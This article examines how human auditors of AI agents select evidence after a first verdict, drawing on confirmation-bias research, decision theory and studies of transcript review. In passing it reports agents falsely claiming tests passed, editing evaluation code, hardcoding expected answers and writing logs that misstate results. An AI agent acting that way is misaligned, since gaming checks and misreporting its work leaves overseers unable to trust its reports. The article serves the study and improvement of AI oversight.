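# How human auditors of AI systems choose which evidence to inspect after a first verdict

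## What does an auditor of an AI system choose when deciding what to look at next?

Auditing an AI system means examining what it did, or what it can do, to judge a claim about it, such as that it answers medical questions correctly or that it finished a programming task without cheating. Auditors rarely read all the material they have. They read some of it and form a *first verdict*, a provisional judgment that further evidence may support or overturn. Deciding what to open, read or test next is *evidence selection*.

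### Who audits, and what they have in front of them

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government institute, evaluates models and works on better ways to measure them, and the United Kingdom has a counterpart. Companies that build models test them with their own staff and hire raters to grade individual answers. Outside auditors work independently of the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that these auditors should verify companies' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, because the public has reason to distrust companies that assess themselves. They write that most outside assessments currently rely on public information and public products. An outside auditor's choice of what to look at next therefore starts from what the company has agreed to share.

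A rater typically sees one output at a time, perhaps beside an alternative answer. A tester works with test cases, each pairing an input with the result a correct system should give. People who evaluate *agents* read *transcripts*, the logs of an agent's runs. Agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides such a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent received before it acted: the task, its constraints, the list of tools and any standing instructions from the developer. Execution is a loop in which the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool and gets back a result or an error message, sometimes thousands of times. The outputs are the final submission, its grade and the rules used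 to grade it. Real transcripts often lack some of this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 coding sessions and found separately recorded reasoning in only 670, where the typical entry was 40 characters long.

Auditors have to select what to read because evaluations can produce so much material. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an exercise in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking puzzles and produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. CAISI notes that reading everything by hand can take too long to be practical. Spot checks can miss rare behaviour such as cheating.

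### One review, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a function that sorts customers' orders by date. The agent makes sixty tool calls and ends with a short message saying that it has fixed the sorting and all tests pass. A reviewer skims the message and judges that the agent solved the task honestly. She can now open the agent's longer summary, its reasoning, its changes to the test files, or the transcript of a second run of the same task.

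The summary is the easiest to read, but the agent wrote it, just as it wrote the message she has already seen. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, an agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of the actions it had taken. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report four claims, so some omission was inevitable. More worrying for the reviewer is a case in which an agent reported that all tests passed, although its log held only file reads and text searches through the test files. No command in it ran the tests. (The sessions all concern coding, so the proportions may differ for other work.)

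Her other options bear on different questions. The reasoning might contain a plan to take a shortcut, or nothing of interest. The changes to the test files bear directly on honesty, since Kirgis and colleagues list documented cases in which agents altered evaluation code so that it reported success. If the reviewer finds that the agent deleted an inconvenient test, she has good grounds to drop her verdict. If the files are untouched, she has ruled out only one way of cheating. The agent could still have written the expected answers straight into the program or copied a later fix from the project's history, and Kirgis and colleagues list cases of both. The second run would help her judge whether the agent can do the task reliably, but it can't establish how the agent got through the first.

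*Confirming evidence* is an item that the reviewer expects, before opening it, to support her first verdict, and *disconfirming evidence* is an item that she expects to count against it. The summary is confirming evidence because she has good reason to think it will repeat the message. The test files are harder to classify because reviewers may open them with different expectations. One reviewer may be looking for tampering, while another is sure that the files are clean and wants to write "test files unchanged" in her notes. An item's diagnostic value, which is how much the reviewer can learn from it, is separate from which side she expects it to favour.

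### Selecting, interpreting, stopping

Suppose an auditor selects the test files to inspect and sees that the agent removed one test. She must then interpret the removal as either tampering or the cleanup of an outdated test, and decide whether to stop or open something else. The everyday term "confirmation bias" covers one-sided search, interpretation and memory, so a finding published under that name may concern any of them.

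An experiment with a coding agent makes it possible to count failures at each act. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use the agent to write short functions. None of them took part as a professional auditor. On some tasks the researchers planted a "silent defect", an error in the agent's code that the supplied checks did not catch. They obtained 71 usable attempts at such tasks:

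| How far the participant got | Attempts (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk tied to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |

Six attempts stopped at the compulsory check. In 23, the participant continued with a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, and in five the participant checked a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. Misreading was less common. In five attempts, the participant had the revealing result on the screen but did not see what it meant.

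Sometimes only a specific check will reveal a defect. In one task, the agent's code for a billing program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A participant who tested cancelled charges would have been testing a real requirement but seen nothing wrong. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should be zero. In this sample, people missed more defects by choosing the wrong check than by misreading the right one. Participants resolved 8% of the planted defects on one task and 75% on another, so the proportions depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

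Auditors given the same evidence can still misinterpret it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took 99 claims from agents' reports and had a human coder and a language model each judge, from the same logs, whether the agent had done what it claimed. The human accepted 36 of the claims and the model accepted 66. Neither had to choose what to look at, so the difference doesn't show how either would have searched.

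Stopping is the hardest of the three to isolate. Participants in the Python experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference alone doesn't show that participants gave up too early on the tasks where they missed it.

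For the same reason, a study of one act cannot settle questions about the others. An experiment that gives every participant the same two pieces of evidence measures interpretation, while one that only asks participants to tick the titles of reports they would like to read measures selection. Final accuracy combines the effects of all these acts. Dissanayake and colleagues ran two rounds with feedback in between. The share of silent-defect tasks on which people made additional checks barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.4%, so counting only whether people checked would have shown no improvement. But the share on which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Relevant checks also became more common, rising from 50% to 63%, though a change of that size could be chance in so small a sample.

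### Whose verdict it is

A reviewer may form the first verdict herself from material she has read, or she may adopt an *inherited verdict*, one supplied by an AI system's own answer, an automated detector or an earlier reviewer. The reviewer of the sorting function did some of both. She accepted the agent's report that the tests passed and concluded for herself that it had worked honestly.

Large evaluations are set up so that human auditors inherit a first verdict. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes "scanners", programs that search transcripts for a pattern and can flag cases for a person to review. Some match keywords and others use a language model. CAISI used a language-model tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people then validated each case of successful cheating that the tool reported. A reviewer who starts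 from such a report can clear an agent that did not cheat. But because the tool has already made part of the selection, she will find cheating it missed only if she also reads unflagged transcripts.

A passing test can play the same role. In the Python experiment, the instructions explained that the supplied checks covered only basic functionality, yet one participant said afterwards that when both his own test cases and the checks passed, he "assumed the solution was correct". This sort of lapse is called *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking or overlooking what contradicts it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes another instance, in which an agent was filling a takeaway order in a web browser. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in the cart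 when there were only two.

A verdict that a reviewer inherits may affect her differently from one she reached herself. She has less invested in a detector's flag, so she may feel free to reject it. But she may also trust the detector more than her own skim of a message. Which effect is stronger has to be tested with flags, since an experiment on people's own opinions does not measure it.

Motives also affect the choice. *Accuracy motivation* is the wish to reach the correct conclusion, and *defence motivation* is the wish to keep or justify a conclusion one already holds. A reviewer who has told her manager that the agent is honest has something to defend, and so does an employee whose team is waiting to release the model. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards against institutional conflicts of interest, including mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a cooling-off period for people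 who move between auditing and industry. These rules govern who does the auditing, but they don't determine which file an independent auditor opens next.

An auditor's choice of file doesn't show her motive. She may open the test files to find out whether she was wrong, or to prepare a reply that will win an argument.

### How researchers measure the choice

The simplest laboratory method is to offer people a list of items, with titles or one-line descriptions that make clear which side each favours, and count which ones they request. The researcher then knows exactly what was on offer. However, participants don't have to find the evidence or work out which side it favours, as the reader of a transcript does. A request also does not prove that the person read the item.

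Software can record clicks and opened files during more natural work, but these records don't capture what people think or which information they look at when it is already on the screen. Dissanayake and colleagues compared resolved with unresolved defects and found that the amount of cursor movement did not distinguish them, but the share of time without typing did (62% against 43%). They suggest that people were reading or reasoning during the pauses, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the logs.

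Viewing time and eye tracking measure attention more directly, but a long look can mean care or confusion. The gaze data from the same experiment are a reason for caution. Across all tasks, people who resolved the defect fixated on fewer points per minute than those who missed it. But the 16 participants who resolved one defect and missed another fixated on more points per minute when they resolved the defect.

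The order in which a reviewer opens items gives information that totals don't. The first item she opens after her verdict is a fairly clean sign of how she selects evidence, because each later choice also depends on what the earlier items contained. Order also reflects the layout of the screen, since people may start at the top.

The test cases people write themselves are the closest thing to a record of what they thought might fail. Someone who tests a charge with an equal refund almost certainly chose that case deliberately. But a person who finds the error by reading the code writes no test, and some participants asked the agent to generate the tests, so it is unclear whose choice the researcher is measuring. Someone also has to classify each message and test by its purpose. In the Python experiment, two coders agreed on 75% of the sample they both classified.

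Researchers can also ask people how they check an AI system's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent's logs or reasoning during a run, and most never looked for the reasoning at all. They reviewed the finished code afterwards and relied on the agent's plan and test results in place of closer checking. Interviews can cover real work that laboratory studies don't record, but people can report only what they noticed and remember. Self-ratings have a similar limit. In 34 of 43 failed attempts at silent-defect tasks, the Python users rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, averaging higher for the defects they caught.

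All these measures bear on whether people seek support for a first verdict only if we also know what each person believed when choosing what to check. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants about their confidence after each task, not before they began checking. Their counts can therefore distinguish relevant checks from irrelevant ones, but not participants who hoped the code would pass from those who were trying to make it fail.

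## Which piece of evidence ought a reviewer to inspect next?

The reviewer of the sorting function thinks the agent worked honestly, and she has time to open one more item. A good choice is an item that can improve her verdict. Decision theory offers a way to calculate how much an item would improve it, using the chance that she is wrong, how different the item would look if she were wrong, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

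### What a look is worth

Suppose that agents cheat in 20% of runs (all numbers here are invented). The reviewer can read the agent's longer summary or its changes to the test files. Agents claim honest work in the summary of 98% of clean runs and 90% of cheating runs. They leave the test files unedited in 97% of clean runs and 30% of cheating runs.

The *likelihood ratio* measures what a particular result teaches. With the bar read as "given that", it is

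likelihood ratio = P(result | clean) / P(result | cheating)

The reviewer multiplies her odds by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. She starts at four to one in favour of a clean run, which puts the probability of cheating at 0.2. A summary claiming honest work has a ratio of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and lowers that probability only to 0.187. If she inspects the test files instead, finding them unedited has a ratio of about 3.2 and lowers the probability to 0.072. Edited files are 23 times as likely in a cheating run as in a clean one, and finding them raises it to 0.85.

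She has to choose before she knows which result she will get, so she needs an average over the possible results. Let *p* be the probability of cheating, *M* the cost of missing a cheat and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Clearing the run has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and treating it as cheating has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The best verdict is the one with the smaller loss:

expected loss = the smaller of *p* × *M* and (1 − *p*) × *F*

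The *expected value of an inspection* is the expected loss of the best verdict now, minus the expected loss of the best verdict after the inspection. To calculate the second figure, the reviewer works out the expected loss of the best verdict under each possible result, weights it by that result's probability, and adds up the weighted losses.

| What she inspects | Expected loss, equal costs (*M* = *F* = 1) | Expected loss, missed cheat ten times as costly (*M* = 10, *F* = 1) |
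| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing more | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| The summary | 0.196 | 0.800 |
| The file changes | 0.084 | 0.624 |

If both kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad, the expected loss is the chance of a wrong verdict. If she reads the file changes, she will wrongly clear the cheating runs with untouched files (0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06) and wrongly condemn the clean runs with edited ones (0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024), so her total chance of error is 0.084. Reading the summary lowers her chance of error by 0.004, while reading the file changes lowers it by 0.116, or 29 times as much. Even if the file changes take ten times as long to read as the summary, they are still the better use of her time.

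In the second column, a missed cheat is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so she should clear a run only if the probability of cheating is below one in eleven. At 0.2, she has to treat the run as cheating even though she thinks it is probably honest. A claim of honest work in the summary would lower the probability only to 0.187, and the absence of one would raise it. Reading the summary is therefore worth nothing, because it can't change her decision. Finding the test files unedited would bring the probability below the threshold and let her clear the run.

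Before opening either item, she should expect it to support her view that the run is clean, with a 96% chance for the summary and an 84% chance for the test files. Both are therefore confirming evidence. Expecting support is not a mistake, but she would be wrong to pick an item that would look much the same whether or not the agent had cheated.

A real reviewer won't know these percentages, but she can often choose with much less information. If everything else in the example stays the same and both pieces of evidence take equal effort to inspect, the test files are a better choice than the summary whenever the agent edits test files in more than 14% of cheating runs.

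The value of an item also depends on what the reviewer has already read. Suppose she finds the files unedited. Suppose also that, within clean runs and within cheating runs, the summary's wording is unrelated to whether the files were edited. If wrongly clearing a run is as bad as wrongly flagging one, reading the summary now has no value, because the run would still be more likely clean than not even if the summary didn't claim honest work.

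Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, note that a full calculation of this kind becomes very complex without major simplifications. They instead use the expected change in belief, which is how far a test will move the tester's probability on average, in either direction. In the example, this is 0.214 for the file changes and 0.026 for the summary. Half of each figure comes from the likely, mildly reassuring result and half from the unlikely, alarming one. Klayman and Ha show that this balance holds generally, which is one reason they doubt that looking for refutations is always the way to learn most. But their measure also counts changes in belief that do not affect the verdict. The summary still scores 0.026 when missing a cheat would be so harmful that reading the summary could not change the verdict.

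### The number task

Much of the case that people select evidence poorly goes back to an experiment in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and the experimenter said whether each set conformed. Students were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

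The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four sets fit the rule, and she said the rule was to add two each time. More tests of this kind could not have shown her the mistake, because every set that increases by two also fits the actual rule.

Six students gave the right rule at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. Those who were right the first time had tried eight sets on average, while those who began with a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. The successful students had also tried many more sets that did not fit the reasons they had written down.

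To discover that "increasing by two" is too narrow, a student has to try a set that breaks it, such as 2, 4, 7, and hear that the set conforms to the real rule anyway. A "no" to 6, 4, 2 doesn't show this, because "increasing by two" also predicts a "no" for that set.

Wason considered more charitable explanations. Students used to number puzzles may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6. Ten of the thirteen who announced a single wrong rule got the right one at their next announcement, so many could evidently eliminate a rule once the experimenter's feedback had taught them that a well-supported one could be false. A reviewer who clears a cheating run may never learn of the mistake.

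*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* points out that people can also solve the task without trying to refute their own rule. Klayman and Ha describe a version by Tweney and colleagues in which the experimenter labelled each set DAX or MED instead of answering yes or no. Sets that fit the old rule were DAX, and all others were MED. People did much better, although they tried even fewer sets that they expected to fall outside the rule they were testing. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each, and a set they expected to be MED could turn out to be DAX.

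### When a positive test is the efficient one

Klayman and Ha argue that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is a general habit of making *positive tests*. A positive test checks a case where one's hypothesis predicts that the feature sought will appear, while a *negative test* checks a case where it predicts that the feature won't. Which kind of test can expose an error depends on how the hypothesis is wrong.

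An auditor might see a medical model give several wrong doses for children and form a first verdict that it fails only on children's doses. A positive test of this verdict is another question about a child's dose, and a negative test is any other medical question.

| Where the model really fails | Her hypothesis is | What a positive test can reveal | What a negative test can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
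| All questions about doses | Too narrow | Nothing, since every child's dose is wrong | An adult's dose that is wrong |
| Doses of liquid medicines, at any age | Partly right | A child's tablet dose that is right | An adult's liquid dose that is wrong |
| Infants' doses only | Too broad | An older child's dose that is right | Nothing, since every other answer is right |

The first row is the students' position in the number task. An auditor there can ask only about children, become more confident with every wrong answer, and miss that the model also gives adults wrong doses. In the last row, the usual advice to look outside one's hypothesis would mislead her just as badly, and she normally can't tell which row she is in.

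She may still have a rough idea of how common failures are, and Klayman and Ha show that this is enough to choose by. Say the model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The auditor's hypothesis also picks out 100 questions, and 60 of them are real failures. A positive test then has a 40% chance of proving her wrong. The other 40 failures are scattered among the 900 questions she thinks are safe, so a negative test has a chance of only 4.4%. More generally, if failures make up a share *p* of all cases and her hypothesis picks out about the same share, then

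chance that a positive test refutes it / chance that a negative test refutes it = (1 − *p*) / *p*

This ratio is 9 when *p* is 0.1, and it is greater than 1 whenever fewer than half of the cases are failures. Checking the cases where she expects failures is therefore often the quickest way for her to learn that her hypothesis is wrong. This advantage disappears if failures are common, and it can also disappear if her hypothesis predicts far more or far fewer failures than there are.

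"Seeking disconfirmation" can mean testing cases where one expects the feature to be absent, or testing the cases most likely to prove one wrong. These are the same cases in the number task but different cases in the medical example, where the second kind are the better ones to test.

Despite their efficiency, the positive tests in the medical example reveal only questions that the auditor wrongly expected the model to fail, not the 40 failures she hasn't thought of. Klayman and Ha give the example of a university that tracks how its admitted students do but not how its rejected applicants do. It can correct its mistaken admissions and keep tightening its criteria without noticing how many good applicants it turns away. Similarly, a reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts can reduce a detector's false alarms without noticing the transcripts it should have flagged.

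Random negative tests would eventually find the missing failures, but when failures are rare, it is quicker to start from known failures and check whether the auditor's hypothesis covers them. Klayman and Ha count this as a positive test too, because the cases are known to have the feature she is looking for. In the medical example, 40 of the 100 failures lie outside her hypothesis, so each known failure has a 40% chance of showing that it is too narrow. The known failures have to come from a source other than her own tests, such as users' complaints, because if she found them all by asking about children, they will all fit the hypothesis.

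Positive tests can also fail because the question is uninformative. In experiments by Snyder and Swann that Klayman and Ha discuss, people trying to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what that person would do to liven up a party, which introverts can answer too. "Are you shy?" is a much better question. Later studies found that people do choose reasonably informative questions when they have the chance, though they still favour ones where "yes" would fit the hypothesis. Asking an agent to explain how it solved a task honestly has a similar problem to the party question, because an agent that cheated can also give a plausible answer.

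### The four cards

Wason's other well-known task is closer to picking a file, because people choose from a fixed set of items. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The claim is that if the letter is a vowel, the number is even, and people have to pick the cards that could show whether this is true.

The right choice is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would refute the claim, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is useless, since the claim allows consonants to have even numbers too. Klayman and Ha report that people most often choose E and 4, or E alone. Both E and 4 are positive tests, the 4 because it already shows the feature in question. Choosing both would make sense if the claim were also that only vowels have even numbers, which "if" often suggests in ordinary speech.

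An auditor faces the same problem when she checks the claim that an agent runs the tests whenever it reports that they passed. She can open runs in which the agent reported a pass, which correspond to the E, and runs whose logs contain no test command, which correspond to the 7. Runs in which the agent did execute the tests correspond to the 4, and nothing in them could count against the claim, even though they look like the natural place to check.

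People do far better when the claim is about something familiar. In Wason and Shapiro's *Natural and Contrived Experience in a Reasoning Problem* (1971), 10 of 16 students solved a concrete version of the problem, compared with 2 of 16 given an abstract one. In another version that Klayman and Ha describe, the claim is that anyone drinking beer in a pub must be over 19. People are much more likely to check the beer drinkers and the under-19s, because they know what a violation would look like. Practice with the logic seems to help less. In a separate experiment, Wason and Shapiro gave students experience of the problem's structure beforehand, but this generally didn't give them insight. I would therefore expect an auditor who knows how agents cheat to choose better files than one who has only learned to try to refute herself, although card problems given to 32 students are thin support for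 that.

### Can one-sided search be defended?

One defence of one-sided checking is that it is reasonable when one kind of error is worse than the other. Klayman and Ha point out that a personnel director may worry much more about hiring someone incompetent than about turning away someone good. He should then spend his time checking the people he judged competent. With a serious infectious disease, a missed case is the worse error, so doctors should re-examine people who tested negative.

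By the same reasoning, an auditor who most fears missing a cheat should look hard at runs she has judged clean, but this is no reason to read their summaries. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, she may be justified in concentrating on one kind of case, but she still needs evidence from it that would look different if she were wrong.

Another defence is that attention is limited and a bias helps to focus it. Vogrin, Wood and Schmickl (2023) tested this idea by simulation in *Confirmation Bias as a Mechanism to Focus Attention Enhances Signal Detection*. Their simulated agents (simple programs, unlike the coding agents above) face a stream of signals of two types, A and B. An unbiased agent detects every signal with the same probability. A biased agent starts the same way, but after detecting its first signal, it becomes permanently more likely to detect that type and less likely,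 by the same amount, to detect the other.

Across randomly chosen settings, the biased agents did better on average than unbiased ones, because the first signal an agent detects, which sets its bias, is more likely to belong to the more common type. Suppose that 80% of signals are type A, the basic detection rate is 50%, and the bias raises that rate by 20 percentage points for the favoured type and lowers it by 20 for the other. An agent biased towards A then detects 62% of all signals, and one biased towards B detects 38%. Four in five agents become biased towards A, so the average is about 57%, against 50% without bias. When A and B are equally common, the bias makes no difference. The bias lowers overall detection when the basic rate is already so high that it can rise only a little for one type but fall a long way for the other.

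Vogrin and colleagues conclude that being biased is nearly always an advantage in this task, which seems too strong to me, even on their own rules. In their example, foragers look out for anacondas and berries. Detecting an anaconda gains 2 points and missing one loses 10, while detecting a berry gains 1 point and missing one loses 1. If 30% of the signals come from anacondas, most foragers notice a berry first and become worse at seeing snakes. With a base detection rate of 50% and a bias that shifts it by 20 percentage points, the average score per signal is about −1.38 for biased foragers and −1.20 for unbiased ones. The bias favours whatever is common, which is harmful when the rarer thing is the dangerous one, as is usually the case for auditors looking for occasional cheating.

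The simulation also rewards detecting signals, whereas an auditor has to reach a true verdict. Vogrin and colleagues acknowledge that their biased agents end up with a skewed sample, which can distort the agents' view of the world. The agents also never revise their bias or mistake one signal for the other. *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, by Lefebvre and Summerfield, uses simulations too, and finds that a bias towards confirming information can make decisions more accurate by keeping chance variation from swaying them. But this finding is about learning from results already seen, so it doesn't show which file a reviewer should open.

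In the simulation, biased agents in the same environment noticed quite different things because they had started from different signals. Vogrin and colleagues suggest that a group of such agents may explore more widely as a result. A team of auditors might also explore more widely if its members began with different transcripts. If they all start from the same flag, they are likely to share the same bias.

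## Do people look for support once they have decided?

In Wason's number task, students couldn't know before a test whether the answer would support their rule. People can know this in experiments on *selective exposure*, which is psychologists' name for preferring information that agrees with one's decision or attitude. They first decide something and then choose from articles whose titles show which side each one takes, so someone who picks mostly agreeing titles knows she will get support.

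### One title at a time

Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, noticed that earlier experiments usually presented information differently from how people get it in most real decisions. Participants saw all the article titles at once, ticked the ones they wanted and read the articles afterwards, if at all. Outside the laboratory, people usually come across items one at a time and have to choose or reject each without knowing what will come next.

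In their four experiments, they asked Munich students whether health insurance should pay for alternative medicine, a subject of political debate in Germany. Each student made a preliminary decision, knowing they would make a final one later. The students could then choose from 16 one-page statements by experts. Half the statements supported the student's decision and half conflicted with it, and a two-sentence summary of each showed which side it took.

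In the first experiment, 18 students received a list of all 16 summaries and marked the statements they wanted. Another 18 received the summaries in eight pairs, each with one supporting and one conflicting statement. They could choose either, both or neither, and read what they had chosen before seeing the next pair. Both groups preferred supporting statements, but the preference was stronger among those who chose pair by pair.

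The second experiment, with 60 students, separated two things that had changed together. Students saw the summaries either all at once or one at a time, and they read the chosen statements either immediately or at the end. The way the summaries arrived affected the preference, while the time of reading made no reliable difference. With only 15 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reading. (Jonas and colleagues report a significant preference for support in all four groups. For the students who had the full list and read at the end, however, the published mean and standard deviation are compatible with no preference at all.)

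| Average requests per student | Supporting | Conflicting | Difference | Supporting share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, full list | 3.17 | 2.39 | 0.78 | 57% |
| Experiment 1, in pairs | 5.28 | 2.94 | 2.33 | 64% |
| Experiment 2, full list | 3.37 | 2.33 | 1.03 | 59% |
| Experiment 2, one at a time | 5.57 | 2.80 | 2.77 | 67% |
| Experiment 4, full list | 2.33 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 65% |
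| Experiment 4, one at a time | 5.13 | 2.07 | 3.07 | 71% |

Jonas and colleagues measure the bias as the number of supporting statements people request minus the number of conflicting ones. This difference can grow just because people request more statements, even if the mix hardly changes. Students who chose in sequence requested many more statements altogether, but the supporting share rose by only about seven percentage points each time, and they requested no fewer conflicting statements than the other students.

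One possible explanation was that people try to be fair but lose count without a list in front of them. In the third experiment, 17 students chose from eight summaries shown one at a time, received a sheet showing their choices, and then chose from a list of eight more. They could have used the second half to correct any imbalance, but on average they chose 0.9 more supporting than opposing statements in the first half and 1.1 more in the second.

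Jonas and colleagues think that each new summary makes people reconsider their decision and become more committed to it. In the fourth experiment, students who saw the summaries one at a time rated their commitment at 8.4 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for those who had the full list. Both this gap and the gap in bias disappeared among students who first had to rate each statement's likely quality. Confidence averaged 8.6 whether or not students had the full list. Commitment statistically accounted for part of the effect that seeing summaries one at a time had on search.

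Students rated their commitment after making all their requests, which weakens this evidence because asking for five supporting statements may have made them feel committed. Jonas and colleagues acknowledge that they measured commitment late and used a single question for each feeling.

What people decide may also affect whether they look for support. Only 16 of the 173 students in the four experiments decided against paying for alternative medicine, and those 16 showed no clear preference for supporting statements. In two of the experiments, they asked for more conflicting statements than supporting ones. Jonas and colleagues speculate that explicitly rejecting something makes people feel they should hear the other side. If so, a reviewer who suspects an agent of cheating might search more fairly than one who has cleared it, but 16 students are far too few to establish that.

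A reviewer who opens log entries one by one is in much the same position as the students who chose in sequence. She decides whether to expand each tool call's output without knowing what later entries contain. Someone who works from a table of flagged runs is closer to the students with the full list. But unlike most readers of logs, the students knew which side each item took, and they had little at stake, since their reward was a chocolate bar. However, Jonas and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of managers making an investment decision preferred supporting information at least as strongly as groups of students did.

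### A second look at the dots

People often have convictions about health policy, but Kaanders and colleagues (2022), in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, asked a question nobody has a stake in, whether the left or right patch on a screen contained more dots. In their first experiment, 28 people saw each patch for 0.7 seconds, chose one and rated their confidence. They then had four seconds to look again, using keys to switch between the patches as they liked, before choosing a second time. Each person did this 200 times. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so people were right about 70% of the time, and paid them for accuracy and for honest confidence ratings.

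The answer depends on the difference between two counts, so the researchers saw no reason for people to favour either patch. But people looked longer at the one they had chosen. The effect of their choice on viewing time was over a third larger when they were one standard deviation more confident than usual. People who looked longer at the chosen patch were also less likely to change their minds.

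The second experiment, which used eye tracking with 18 people, also tested whether the extra looking kept them from changing their minds. In one session, the experimenters controlled how long people saw each patch, and in two-thirds of the trials they showed one patch for three times as long as the other. This imbalance had almost no effect on whether people switched. When people could choose where to look, the relation between looking and switching was as strong as before.

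Kaanders and colleagues conclude that one-sided looking entrenches a choice only when people select the evidence themselves. But doubt about the choice may also partly determine where people look. Someone who begins to doubt her choice may look at the other patch and then switch, whereas doubt can't affect viewing times set by an experimenter. The researchers reject a similar explanation, that viewing time simply reflects confidence, because they say it was related to confidence in the second choice only in the first experiment. However, their results section reports the relation in both experiments. Accuracy also didn't clearly differ between free and fixed viewing, so the experiment doesn't show that one-sided looking did any harm.

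Looking at the chosen patch also differs from requesting an article known to agree with one's view, because the patch may turn out to have fewer dots than it first seemed to. Similarly, an auditor who has judged model A safer than model B and goes back to A's transcripts is giving her favoured answer more attention, but she may still find a failure there.

The display may have caused part of the tilt. The screen marked the chosen patch throughout, with a green tick in the first experiment and a coloured circle in the second, and the researchers concede that this may have influenced where people looked. Review software that shows a verdict beside one run could have a similar effect.

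### A preference before a decision

In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013) tested whether merely leaning towards a choice would also bias the search. In their first study, 88 students read about a camera and a resort hotel. For each, they moved an unmarked slider towards buying or not buying, then chose at least five of 15 customer reviews, which were labelled only with their ratings, from one to five stars. After each review, students rated how favourable it was and moved the slider again.

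Students who leaned towards buying did not choose more favourable reviews than students who leaned against it. A second study found the same with 36 students and four products, from a light bulb to a laptop. But students judged the reviews to be more favourable to their current leaning than the star ratings warranted, by 3.9 points on a 101-point scale in the first study and 3.7 in the second.

In the third study, 60 online participants chose posts to read about a laptop. The posts came from the manufacturer's site, a fan site, a hostile blog and a retailer's customer pages. Each participant chose five posts, announced a decision and then chose three more.

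| Share of posts from favourable sources | Leaning towards or decided on buying | Leaning towards or decided on not buying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the decision | 38% | 36% |
| After the decision | 57% | 30% |

Buyers and non-buyers had almost the same odds of picking a favourable source before the decision (odds ratio 1.08). Afterwards, buyers' odds were 3.09 times those of non-buyers. This difference reflects an ordinary amount of selective exposure. Chaxel and colleagues cite a review by Hart and colleagues (2009), which found an average of 1.92 supporting items chosen for each conflicting one. In their own study, buyers took 57% of their posts from the side supporting their decision, and non-buyers took 70%. The bias in evaluation was present both before and after the decision.

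Chaxel and colleagues suggest that people can tell when their search is one-sided and know that this can lead to a bad decision, but don't notice when they read one-sidedly. Participants rated searching for support as undesirable. Across the three studies, 127 of the 148 people whose accounts the coders could classify described a balanced strategy, and only one described seeking mainly positive reviews. An auditor could therefore select a balanced set of files and still read them one-sidedly.

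The Munich students favoured support and these participants, before deciding, did not, perhaps because the two studies asked for different things. Jonas and colleagues asked for a decision between two options, even if they called it preliminary, while Chaxel and colleagues asked only for a position on a slider. Chaxel and colleagues think that stating a tentative decision may be enough to make people feel they have decided. This fits an earlier experiment they describe, in which Carlson and Guha (2011) asked people which of two backpacks was ahead, as in a horse race, and found no bias towards the leader.

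The experiments differed in other ways too. A five-star scale makes it easy for people to spread their choices, and a set of 15 reviews covers many aspects of a product. The number of items can even reverse the preference. Chaxel and colleagues report an experiment by Fischer and others in which people favoured support when they had ten items to choose from, but favoured opposition when they had one supporting item and one opposing item.

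The comparison within the third study is cleaner, but people always made their last three choices after reading five posts, most of them from unfavourable sources. Buyers may have turned to favourable sources partly because they had read so few posts from them. They may also have lost interest in accuracy, since nothing they read later could change the decision they had announced. The Munich students still had a final decision to make, so a loss of interest in accuracy can't explain their bias so easily.

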